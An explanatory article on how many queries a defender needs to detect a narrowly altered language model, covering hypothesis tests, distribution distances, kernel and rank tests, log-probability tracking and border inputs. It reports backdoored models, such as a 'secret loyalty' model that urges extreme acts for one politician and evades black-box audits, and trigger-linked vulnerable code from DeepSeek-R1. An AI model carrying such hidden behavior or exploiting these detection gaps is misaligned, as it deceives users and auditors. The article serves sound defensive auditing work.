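# How Many Queries It Takes to Detect a Narrow Behavioral Difference Between Two Language Models

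## The question and the quantities that decide the answer

Telling two language models apart by their answers is a problem in statistical testing. A defender has a trusted, unaltered model and can also query a suspect model, a copy that somebody may have changed. The defender sends prompts to both, up to some limit, and compares the answers. If the copy behaves differently everywhere, a few prompts may be enough to detect the change. Detection is harder when the copy matches the original on nearly everything and differs on one topic that the defender doesn't know.

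Companies that serve models over the internet have ordinary reasons to alter them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions compressing models to save money and switching to lighter ones at peak hours, and also backdoors planted by malicious insiders. It cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two of these to rogue employees and one to a bad update. Alterations can also be narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to urge users towards extreme acts in favor of one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the intended conversations and in at most 2.5% of those that narrowly missed the intended conditions.

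### A hypothesis test, with a coin

A language model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) therefore treats a model as a random mapping, where repeating a query gives independent draws from one distribution. Two identical copies of a model can also give different answers, so a single pair of differing answers doesn't show that two models differ. The defender has to test whether the models' answers differ more than chance alone would explain.

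A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether there is a difference, and the tester writes it down before seeing any data. For example, a tester might plan to flip a coin 100 times and call it biased if at least 59 flips come up heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favors heads. A fair coin produces at least 59 heads in about 4.4% of such experiments. This is the false alarm rate, written α, which is the probability that a test reports a difference when there is none. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, it produces at least 59 heads in about 62% of experiments. This is the test's power, the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. In the other 38% or so, the test fails to detect the bias.

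With the number of flips fixed, the tester can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Raising the threshold to 62 heads cuts the false alarm rate to about 1%, but the power drops to about 38%. More flips improve both, and the number needed depends steeply on the size of the bias. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time reaches the 59-head threshold in only about 24% of experiments, and getting back above 60% power takes around 400 flips. Halving the bias quadruples the flips needed because the random scatter in a measured percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips.

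The defender's problem is like comparing two coins when neither is known to be fair. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalizes it as a two-sample test. Prompts x come from the same distribution π for both models. The trusted model answers x with text y with probability P(y|x), and the suspect model does so with probability Q(y|x). The defender collects N prompt-answer pairs from each model and tests the null hypothesis that both sets of pairs come from the same distribution. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues hold the false alarm rate at 5% and look for the test with the most power at small N. They also applied the method to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights.

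### Topic share, on-topic effect and base rate

For a narrow difference, the coin's single bias gives way to three numbers.

The topic share, ε, is the fraction of the defender's queries that fall on the topic where the models differ. It depends as much on how the defender chooses queries as on how the model was changed. A defender who knew the topic could ask only about it, and ε would be 1. If the defender draws prompts from a broad pool, ε is the topic's share of that pool. That may be far from its share of users' queries, so a small ε does not mean that the harm is small. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

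The on-topic effect, δ, is how much more often the suspect model shows the flagged behavior on that topic than the trusted model does. A judge, usually a person or another language model, flags each answer that shows the behavior. This discards most of the information in an answer, but it reduces each answer to a yes or no, so the statistics of coin flips apply.

The base rate, p0, is how often the judge flags the trusted model's answers, rightly or wrongly. If it were zero, one correctly flagged answer from the suspect model would be enough to show that the two models differ. It is seldom zero, partly because judges make mistakes. When Lamerton and Roger compared their judge's labels with human labels on 50 conversations, the two disagreed on five, and in all five the judge had flagged the behavior and the human had not.

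Sometimes the behavior is common even without a trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no trigger words. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the rate for severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike was comparing prompts given to one model, without a trusted copy. If a trusted copy had stayed at 19% on the Tibet prompts, the on-topic effect would be about 8 percentage points, which is hard to detect in a small sample. Lawfare suspected that the Tibet case might be cherry-picked. Such selection would matter statistically, because the highest rate among many measured topics will be high by chance even if nothing differs.

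For example, a defender might spread queries evenly over 1,000 topics and send each query to both models. On 999 topics, both models give a flagged answer 5% of the time. On the remaining topic, the trusted model still does so 5% of the time, but the suspect model does so 25% of the time. The three quantities are then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.20 and p0 = 0.05.

The difference is obvious on the right topic but nearly vanishes across all queries, where the suspect model's rate is 0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 25% = 5.02%. In 10,000 queries, the trusted model produces 500 flagged answers on average and the suspect model 502, while chance typically moves either count by about 22.

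### How far apart the two models are

Statisticians have several ways of measuring the distance between two distributions, and two of them recur in work on this problem. The first is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. In the example, it is 0.20 for judged answers on the altered topic, the same as δ.

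The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence is the average evidence against Q from one answer by P, measured in logarithmic units called nats. On the altered topic it is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.75), or about 0.144 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.225, so one has to say which model comes first. KL divergence adds across independent answers, so ten answers have ten times the KL divergence of one. Total variation distance does not add in this way.

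Both distances shrink in the same way when the difference is narrow. A prompt-answer pair has probability π(x)P(y|x) under the trusted model and π(x)Q(y|x) under the suspect model. The factor π(x) is common to both, so it comes out of the absolute value:

TV over all queries = Σ_x π(x) · TV( P(·|x), Q(·|x) )

The overall distance is thus the average of the distances on single prompts. If the models agree off the topic, every prompt outside it contributes zero. The prompts inside it have total weight ε. Hence:

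TV over all queries = ε × TV on the topic

For the KL divergence π(x) cancels inside the logarithm, and the same steps give

KL over all queries = ε × KL on the topic

In the example, the total variation distance falls from 0.20 to 0.0002 and the KL divergence from 0.144 to 0.000144 nats. Srivastava proves the matching upper limit for someone who sees only the answers. If two models agree outside the topic, they are at most ε apart per query, no matter how much they differ on the topic. Gao and colleagues use a different distance, which compares average features of the answers but averages over prompts in the same way.

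KL divergence adds across queries, so the result extends from one query to a whole audit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study an auditor looking for one anomalous case among M candidates. The audit's total KL divergence equals the expected number of queries that hit the anomalous case times the KL divergence of one answer there, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. In the running example, a thousand random queries include one on-topic query on average. Off-topic queries contribute nothing, so the total is 0.144 nats, the same as for a single on-topic answer.

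That last step assumes that the models agree exactly off the topic, but real alterations tend to leak, shifting the model's outputs on unrelated inputs too. Lamerton and Roger penalized such drift during training and still measured between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) on ordinary chats. That is small, but over ten times the 0.000144 nats per query in the example. A judge who only marks answers as flagged or not would miss nearly all of this drift, though a defender with a closer view of the model might detect more of it.

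### What the defender can see

The provider usually decides how much access the defender gets to the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. These levels matter for counting queries because they determine whether the defender gets sampled text, log-probabilities, or weights and activations.

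With sampled text, the defender sends a prompt and reads the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current third-party evaluations. Each query returns one draw from the model's distribution, and a yes-or-no judgment of that draw gives at most one bit of information.

Log-probabilities directly show part of a model's output distribution. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues queried the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities.

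Suppose the flagged behavior is answering "Yes" where the trusted model mostly says "No", and the probability that the first token is "Yes" is 25% for the suspect model and 5% for the trusted one. A defender who reads sampled text sees one word per query and needs to repeat the prompt a few dozen times on each model to tell these rates apart with any confidence. A defender who reads log-probabilities sees about −1.39 for "Yes" from the suspect model and −3.00 from the trusted one, with one query to each. These values vary between identical requests because of other server traffic and hardware differences, so the defender still needs a statistical test, but the variation is far smaller than the randomness of sampling. The advantage of log-probabilities is less clear when the behavior takes a paragraph to unfold and no single token reveals it.

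Shihab and colleagues also point out that access to the full distribution cannot hurt an auditor, who can always draw samples from it. Any limit on what an auditor with this access can do therefore also applies to one who sees only samples.

Log-probabilities make each measurement more precise, but they describe only the model's response to the prompt that the defender sent and don't show which prompts to try. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of inputs. A defender who holds both models' weights, the stored numbers that define each model, can subtract one set from the other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes an auditor in this position, for whom the difference is exactly what fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) did to each weight matrix. Computing it requires no guess about inputs,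 so the topic share doesn't affect it. Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt, do require a prompt, but one prompt yields many thousands of them, and they may shift even when the visible answer stays the same.

### Whether anything changed, and what changed

Detecting that a model has changed and identifying what changed require different tests. A defender who subtracts two sets of weights and finds a nonzero difference knows that something changed, but may have no idea what.

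*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the first question. Its null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed, and it looks for a cheap test with few false positives and false negatives. Any change counts, however harmless. Such tests can be cheap because leakage makes changes easier to detect, but they tell the defender little. The method of Chauvin and colleagues cannot distinguish a model update from a change in the servers, and they propose it as an alarm that prompts a closer investigation.

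Answering the second question requires a description of the difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives one method for producing it. For each context, a language model reads around 20 pairs of answers and states how the two models seem to differ. A blinded test then checks the statement on fresh answers from the same context, correcting for the number of statements tested. A person can then judge whether the behavior described is harmless. The procedure can produce the right description only if it has already given both models prompts from the context where they differ.

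In the running example, the first question has two possible answers, same or different. The second has 1,001, since the altered topic may be any of the thousand or none. An answer of "different" doesn't prove tampering. Compression or a faulty setup, for example, could explain the difference in any of the 11 Llama services. A search for what changed can also find nothing in a model that somebody altered, if too few of the queries were about the altered topic.

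## Deciding which differences count

Before sending any queries, the defender must choose a null hypothesis, which determines what a verdict of "different" means. Exact equality, the null that Gao and colleagues tested, holds only if the two models have the same probability of giving any particular answer to any particular prompt. A tolerant null holds if some distance between the models is below a preset limit. A behavior-specific null holds unless the suspect model shows one named behavior more often than the trusted model. Under this null, any other change, including a drop in that behavior, counts as no difference.

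In the running example, exact equality is false because one topic in a thousand has changed. The behavior-specific null is also false, provided the defender named the right behavior. Whether the tolerant null is false depends on how the defender applies the tolerance. A defender might accept a total variation distance of up to 0.01 in judged answers, averaged over all queries. The altered model's distance is only 0.0002, so it would pass even if the defender could measure the distance perfectly. A harmless update that raised the flagged rate from 5% to 7% on every topic would fail, because its distance is 0.02. To catch narrow changes, the defender has to apply the tolerance to each topic separately. With a limit of 0.05 per topic, the harmless update passes and the altered model fails, since its distance is 0.20 on one topic.

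### When exact equality is too strict

Identical weights don't guarantee identical log-probabilities, because server traffic and hardware vary. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. A defender who expected exact matches would raise an alarm about every unchanged model. Comparing distributions instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the distributions may differ even with identical weights if the trusted copy runs on the defender's hardware and the suspect copy on the provider's.

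If the null hypothesis is that two models are exactly the same, routine updates also count as differences. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. One provider, Nebius AI, declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly. On another provider's endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

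Collecting more data doesn't help decide which differences count, because a large enough sample exposes any difference, however trivial. *Testing for LLM response differences* gives the example of asking a small version of Llama 3 whether the statistician Fisher was great, with his name written as "RA Fisher" in one prompt and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. Adding the two dots raised the share of "yes" answers from about 87% to about 95%. With rates that far apart, around 200 answers to each prompt would usually be enough to reject equality. The rejection would be statistically correct but useless to anyone who regards the two questions as the same.

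### Real changes in 2025

The three Grok incidents show why the null should concern the answers users receive and not just the weights, since the change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places ahead of each conversation. In February, Grok briefly censored some sources, which xAI attributed to an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that someone changed the prompt without authorization on May 14 to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in threads about unrelated subjects. The instruction concerned one topic, but its effects spread so widely that almost any set of prompts could have revealed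 them.

According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update in July restored deprecated instructions for 16 hours. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. A tester who sent only polite questions could have missed much of the effect, because it depended partly on what was already in the thread. xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), so a comparison of weights would have found nothing. Reading the published prompts wouldn't have been enough either, because the programmer Simon Willison noted that one of the lines blamed for the incident was missing from xAI's published prompt history.

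Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September 2025 in the systems that serve its Claude models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy.

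Like a narrow alteration, the routing bug affected a small share of requests, but a defender could not have raised that share by choosing particular topics. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so a defender who asked every question in one conversation might have seen the fault almost every time or not at all.

Whether such bugs should count depends on the test's purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists routing errors and compiler changes among the things its test should detect, which suits a customer who needs stable service. A defender looking for planted political loyalty would treat stray Thai characters as noise.

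### Naming a behavior and setting a limit

A behavior-specific null lets the defender ignore such noise, but the defender must decide in advance what to look for. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured three behaviors separately: seeking extra resources, accepting human oversight and complying with harmful requests. In a preliminary run covering seven behaviors, two shifted clearly after harmful fine-tuning, but the average over all seven did not move. Combining many behaviors in one score can hide a change, just as averaging over many topics can.

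The null hypothesis also has to specify the model's settings. Kaplan took a model that reasons before answering and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off and the weights unchanged, its answers got steadily worse as that share rose. A test using the default settings could therefore have missed the change.

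A tolerance is meaningful only if the tester sets it before seeing the results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims that compression had barely affected a model's quality, and none of the 16 claims it checked for a numerical tolerance had declared one in advance. Most such claims rest on a small change in average accuracy, which can hide many changes on individual questions that cancel out. The paper also points out that a claim of equivalence needs a null hypothesis that the difference exceeds the tolerance, instead of the usual null of no difference. The tester then has to collect enough data to reject it. If a defender raises an alarm only on proof of a difference, the lack of an alarm may mean only that the defender asked too few questions.

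### Calibrating against harmless differences

The simplest calibration is to compare the trusted model with itself. The difference should be zero on average, and its scatter is the variation to expect when nothing has changed. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT versions in which an unchanged version disagreed with its own earlier answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 self-comparisons for each of five models. They mixed their test prompts with random user traffic so that the control runs would have the same kind of server noise as a real service.

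A permutation test gets a similar baseline from answers the defender already has. If the null of exact equality is true, it doesn't matter which model an answer came from. The defender computes the difference between the two sets of answers, then pools them, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and computes the difference again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. Suppose the defender has 100 answers from each model on the altered topic, with 5 flagged for the trusted model and 25 for the suspect. A random split would put at least 25 of the 30 flagged answers in the suspect's set only about five times in 100,000.

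This works only if both sets of answers were collected under the same conditions, apart from the model. If the defender queries the trusted model on Monday and the suspect on Friday, a change in server load could look like a change in the model. Alternating queries between the two models reduces that risk. When the prompts vary, the defender should shuffle answers between the two sets only within each prompt, so that both sets keep the same mix of prompts.

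Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply a permutation test to the meaning of answers. The test can compare two prompts or two models:

1. Draw k answers from each side.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are within one side and across the two sides.
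3. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are.
4. Shuffle the original answers between the sides and recalculate, to find out how often chance gives a distance at least as large.

The last step shuffles the answers rather than the similarity scores, because the scores are correlated and cannot be shuffled freely. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" may have different probabilities, but their embeddings should be close, so replacing one with the other should barely affect the test. The test can therefore miss any difference the embedding does not capture.

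A test that ignores wording in the answers can still react to trivial changes in the question. Rauba and colleagues also compared prompt changes that should matter with changes that shouldn't. They set the threshold so that the test flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes. It then flagged between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, depending on which of eight models they used, compared with the 5% that random guessing would have flagged.

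*Testing for LLM response differences* deals with this by building harmless variation into the null hypothesis. The user lists rewordings that ought to be equivalent, such as "Professor RA Fisher" or "worked as a statistician". The test estimates the rate of "yes" answers for the new question and for a random selection of these rewordings. It reports a difference only if the gap between the new question's rate and the closest rewording's rate exceeds a threshold. In the experiment, the test rarely flagged the added dots but still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". But the experiment used about 20 million answers, which took 100 hours to generate on one high-end processor and cost about $200. The paper's bound on the false alarm rate fell below 10% only at budgets of at least 2 million answers.

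In model comparisons, a harmlessly altered copy serves the same purpose as a harmless rewording. Kaplan used models fine-tuned on correct medical advice as controls and found that fine-tuning on harmful advice caused a far larger shift. *CANARY* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal states, tested with controls fine-tuned on a benign legal persona and on random tokens. The detector distinguished these controls from unaltered models no better than chance. This matters because a detector that responds to every fine-tuned model can show only that a model was fine-tuned.

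Controls can also set the threshold for raising an alarm. If the suspect is an innocent copy drawn from the same population as 19 controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being farthest from the trusted model. Raising an alarm only when the suspect is farther away than all 19 controls therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5%. A rate of 1% requires 99 controls. This guarantee covers only the kinds of innocent change that the controls represent, so controls fine-tuned on medical advice are little help in setting a threshold for compressed models.

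### The price of tolerance

Allowing small differences can greatly increase the number of samples a test needs. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study distributions over n possible outcomes. Distinguishing identical distributions from ones that are far apart takes a number of samples proportional to √n when one distribution is known, and to n^(2/3) when both are unknown. Distinguishing close distributions from ones that are far apart takes about n/log n samples if the tolerated distance is half the distance to be detected, a result they credit to Valiant and Valiant. For a million outcomes, ignoring constant factors, these come to 1,000, 10,000 and about 72,000 samples.

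The exact test needs relatively few queries because it can rely on repeated answers. Suppose the trusted model gives a million possible answers with equal probability. If the suspect model favors some of them, its answers repeat more often. The number of pairs of answers grows with the square of the number of answers, so repeats start to appear after about a thousand answers, when the tester still hasn't seen most of the possibilities. An excess of repeats shows that the distributions differ, even if the tester doesn't know which answers are responsible.

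With a tolerance, the excess of repeated pairs is no longer enough to decide whether a suspect passes. If half the answers become 40% more likely and the other half 40% less likely, the total variation distance is 0.20 and the rate of repeated pairs rises by 16%. The rate also rises by 16% if 625 answers become 17 times as likely, but the distance is then only about 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first suspect should fail and the second should pass, but counting pairs cannot separate them. Counting triples would separate them, but an adversary can design distributions whose rates of repeated triples and larger groups also match. In the worst case, the tester has to roughly estimate the sizes of the deviations across all possible answers, which takes nearly as many samples as there are answers.

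A very small tolerance costs little. Write τ for the tolerated distance and d for the distance the test must detect. Up to a logarithmic factor, Canonne and colleagues show that tolerance adds about

n × max( τ/d², (τ/d²)² )

samples. With a million outcomes and d = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.25 adds about a million samples on this formula, while a tolerance of 0.001 adds about 4,000, fewer than an exact test of two unknown distributions already needs. Canonne and colleagues also note that statisticians have long warned against exact nulls, since real distributions are seldom known precisely.

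These are worst-case results, and for whole texts even √n queries would be far too many to run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible 50-token answers. Practical tests therefore reduce each answer to something simpler, such as its first token, an embedding or a judge's yes or no. A yes-or-no judgment leaves only two outcomes per topic, so most of the extra queries are no longer needed.

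Ignoring small differences leaves a smaller gap to detect, which takes more queries. In the running example, the defender might ignore increases of up to 5 percentage points on any topic. The altered topic's 20-point increase then exceeds the limit by only 15 points. Since the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the gap, the defender needs about 1.8 times as many on that topic as when no increase is ignored. Ignoring increases of up to 10 points would require about four times as many.

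## Testing whether anything changed at all

A defender who only wants to know whether the suspect model differs from the trusted one may not need to find the altered topic. Training usually changes weights that a model uses for every prompt, so teaching it something about one topic also shifts its answers on others. If these shifts are large enough, almost any question will reveal the change, regardless of the topic share.

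Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on computer code, using a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small. They then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After 42 steps, a single pass through the data, their test could already distinguish the model from the original more than half the time. They concluded that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text.

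Even weak leakage adds up over a whole answer. At the 0.0019 to 0.0043 nats per token that Lamerton and Roger measured, a 50-token answer would carry about 0.10 to 0.22 nats of evidence, roughly a thousand times as much as a random judged query in the running example. When a difference is small, the best possible test needs about 3.1 nats to reach 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate, so 15 to 35 ordinary answers would be enough. But this assumes that the defender knows exactly how the two models' probabilities differ. Real tests have to work without that knowledge, and they discard part of the evidence.

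### Comparing whole answers

The test that Gao and colleagues published in 2024 set the pattern for later work. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{ y_i = y′_i }

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the tokens at position i match and 0 if they don't. The test has four steps:

1. Pick 25 prompts and draw an average of 10 answers to each from both models, with at most 50 tokens per answer.
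2. Calculate k for every pair of answers to the same prompt.
3. Combine the averages into the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD: the average k between two trusted answers, plus the average between two suspect answers, minus twice the average between one of each.
4. Compare the result with the values that arise when both sets of answers come from the trusted model.

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two suspect answers also match at 12, and a trusted and a suspect answer match at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

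With this kernel, the MMD for one prompt works out to

MMD = Σ_i Σ_v ( P_i(v) − Q_i(v) )²

where P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that the trusted and suspect models put token v at position i. The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position. This works with few samples because two answers can share many tokens without being identical. A kernel that counts only identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but with 10 answers per prompt it may never see the same answer twice.

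However, the test does not account for how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" with equal probability, while another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" with equal probability. Each token is as frequent at each position in one model as in the other, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting an altered model with 10 answers per prompt, or about 250 from each model. The alterations were quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

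Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, spread their queries more widely. They ask the suspect model each of 100 prompts only once, and draw the repeated answers from the trusted model, which the defender runs locally:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the suspect model and 100 from the trusted model.
2. Score each answer by how surprising the trusted model finds it. At every position, the trusted model orders all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places in that order.
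3. Calculate the fraction of trusted answers that score lower than the suspect's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Test whether the 100 resulting fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models are identical, the suspect's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so its rank among the others is equally likely to be high or low. If the suspect tends to choose less likely tokens, too many of the fractions will be close to 1. The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n fractions sorted as r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_n, it is

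ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i )²

Each term compares a fraction with the value it would have if all n fractions were evenly spaced, so a large ω² means the fractions cluster somewhere.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some queries to an altered model. They allowed each test 100 queries to the provider and averaged its power as the share sent to the altered model varied from 0% to 100%. For three models quantized to 4 bits, average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for the rank test and 0.21 to 0.63 for the kernel test. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt designed to disable safety training, average power was 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the kernel test. Both tests mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantization.

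A test would average 0.89 if it always failed when the altered model gave fewer than 11% of the answers and always succeeded above that. The real curve is smoother, but the 11% threshold gives a rough idea of how large a share the test needs. A topic share of 0.1% is far too small, so in the running example the rank test would have to detect the change through leakage.

Random sampling is the main obstacle for both tests, and a cooperative provider can remove most of the randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the provider reveals the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The defender feeds the provider's answer through the trusted model, applies the same random choices and checks whether the same tokens come out. More than 98% of tokens matched when the model was unaltered. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly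 from 300 tokens, or six 50-token answers. Without the seed, the defender can still ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model is supposed to always choose its most likely token.

### Log-probabilities of a single token

Log-probabilities also avoid the randomness of sampling, and they don't require the seed. The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. After N such requests to each model, the defender averages the log-probability of each token and calculates

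S = (1/m) Σ_i | ā_i − b̄_i |

where m is the number of distinct tokens returned, and ā_i and b̄_i are the two models' averages for token i. If a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test then determines whether S is larger than server noise would explain.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 chat examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

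Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 with 10 requests to each model. The kernel test scored 0.670, and comparing the models' accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year for log-probabilities, $146 for the kernel test and $332 for the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the kernel test worked reliably only when half the weights were deleted. The kernel test scored low partly because most of the changes in the benchmark are much smaller than those the test was designed to detect.

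All the tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. In one model with half a billion parameters, a single step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match that distance. LoRA is common, so a narrow alteration could easily be this hard to detect even if nobody tried to hide it.

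The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities, which most endpoints don't, and accepts very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* achieves similar sensitivity using only sampled tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first output tokens have nearly equal probability.

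These prompts are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences between logits, the scores a model gives to tokens. The software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, and a defender who knew the original split would need about 250,000 answers to detect the change with 80% power. At temperature 0.01, the same change moves the split to 73–27, and about 27 answers are enough.

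The paper's theorem generalizes this example. Suppose an alteration moves the weights a small distance c in direction h, and the defender draws n answers to one prompt. The probability that the best possible test misses the change is then approximately

Φ( z − c √n · SNR(h) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff set by the false alarm rate, 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The approximation becomes exact as n grows and the change shrinks at a rate that keeps c√n fixed. The prompt and the temperature affect the miss probability only through SNR(h), the signal-to-noise ratio. If this ratio is zero, the formula gives a miss probability of 95%, so the test raises an alarm no more often than it would for an unaltered model.

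Let v_i be the rate at which token i's logit changes as the weights move in direction h. The signal-to-noise ratio is then given by

SNR² = Var(v) / T²

where Var(v) is the variance of v_i when token i is drawn from the model's output distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, there are two cases:

- If one token has the highest logit, it takes nearly all the probability. A variance over a single possible outcome is zero, and it approaches zero like e^(−g/T), where g is the logit gap to the runner-up. This shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal-to-noise ratio vanishes.
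- If two tokens are tied, each keeps half the probability, so the variance stays at (v₁ − v₂)²/4. Dividing by T² then makes the ratio grow without limit.

Suppose the two logits move apart at a rate of 1, and no other token matters. If the logits differ by 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces SNR² from about 0.20 to 0.005. If they are tied, the same temperature change raises SNR² from 0.25 to 25. SNR² fails to rise at a tie only when a change shifts both logits equally, and the paper shows that almost no direction h does this.

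Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make some prompts behave as if tied. To find these prompts, called border inputs, the method sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that give more than one answer. It found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, and it needed fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested.

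A test then samples five border inputs three times each and compares the 15 one-token answers with 50 stored reference answers per prompt. It uses five prompts because a single perfectly tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, while the probability that five tied prompts all do so is about 0.1%. On an expanded TinyChange benchmark, this test scored an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The kernel test scored 0.61 at temperature zero, and 0.88 with a budget of $67. Border inputs still scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

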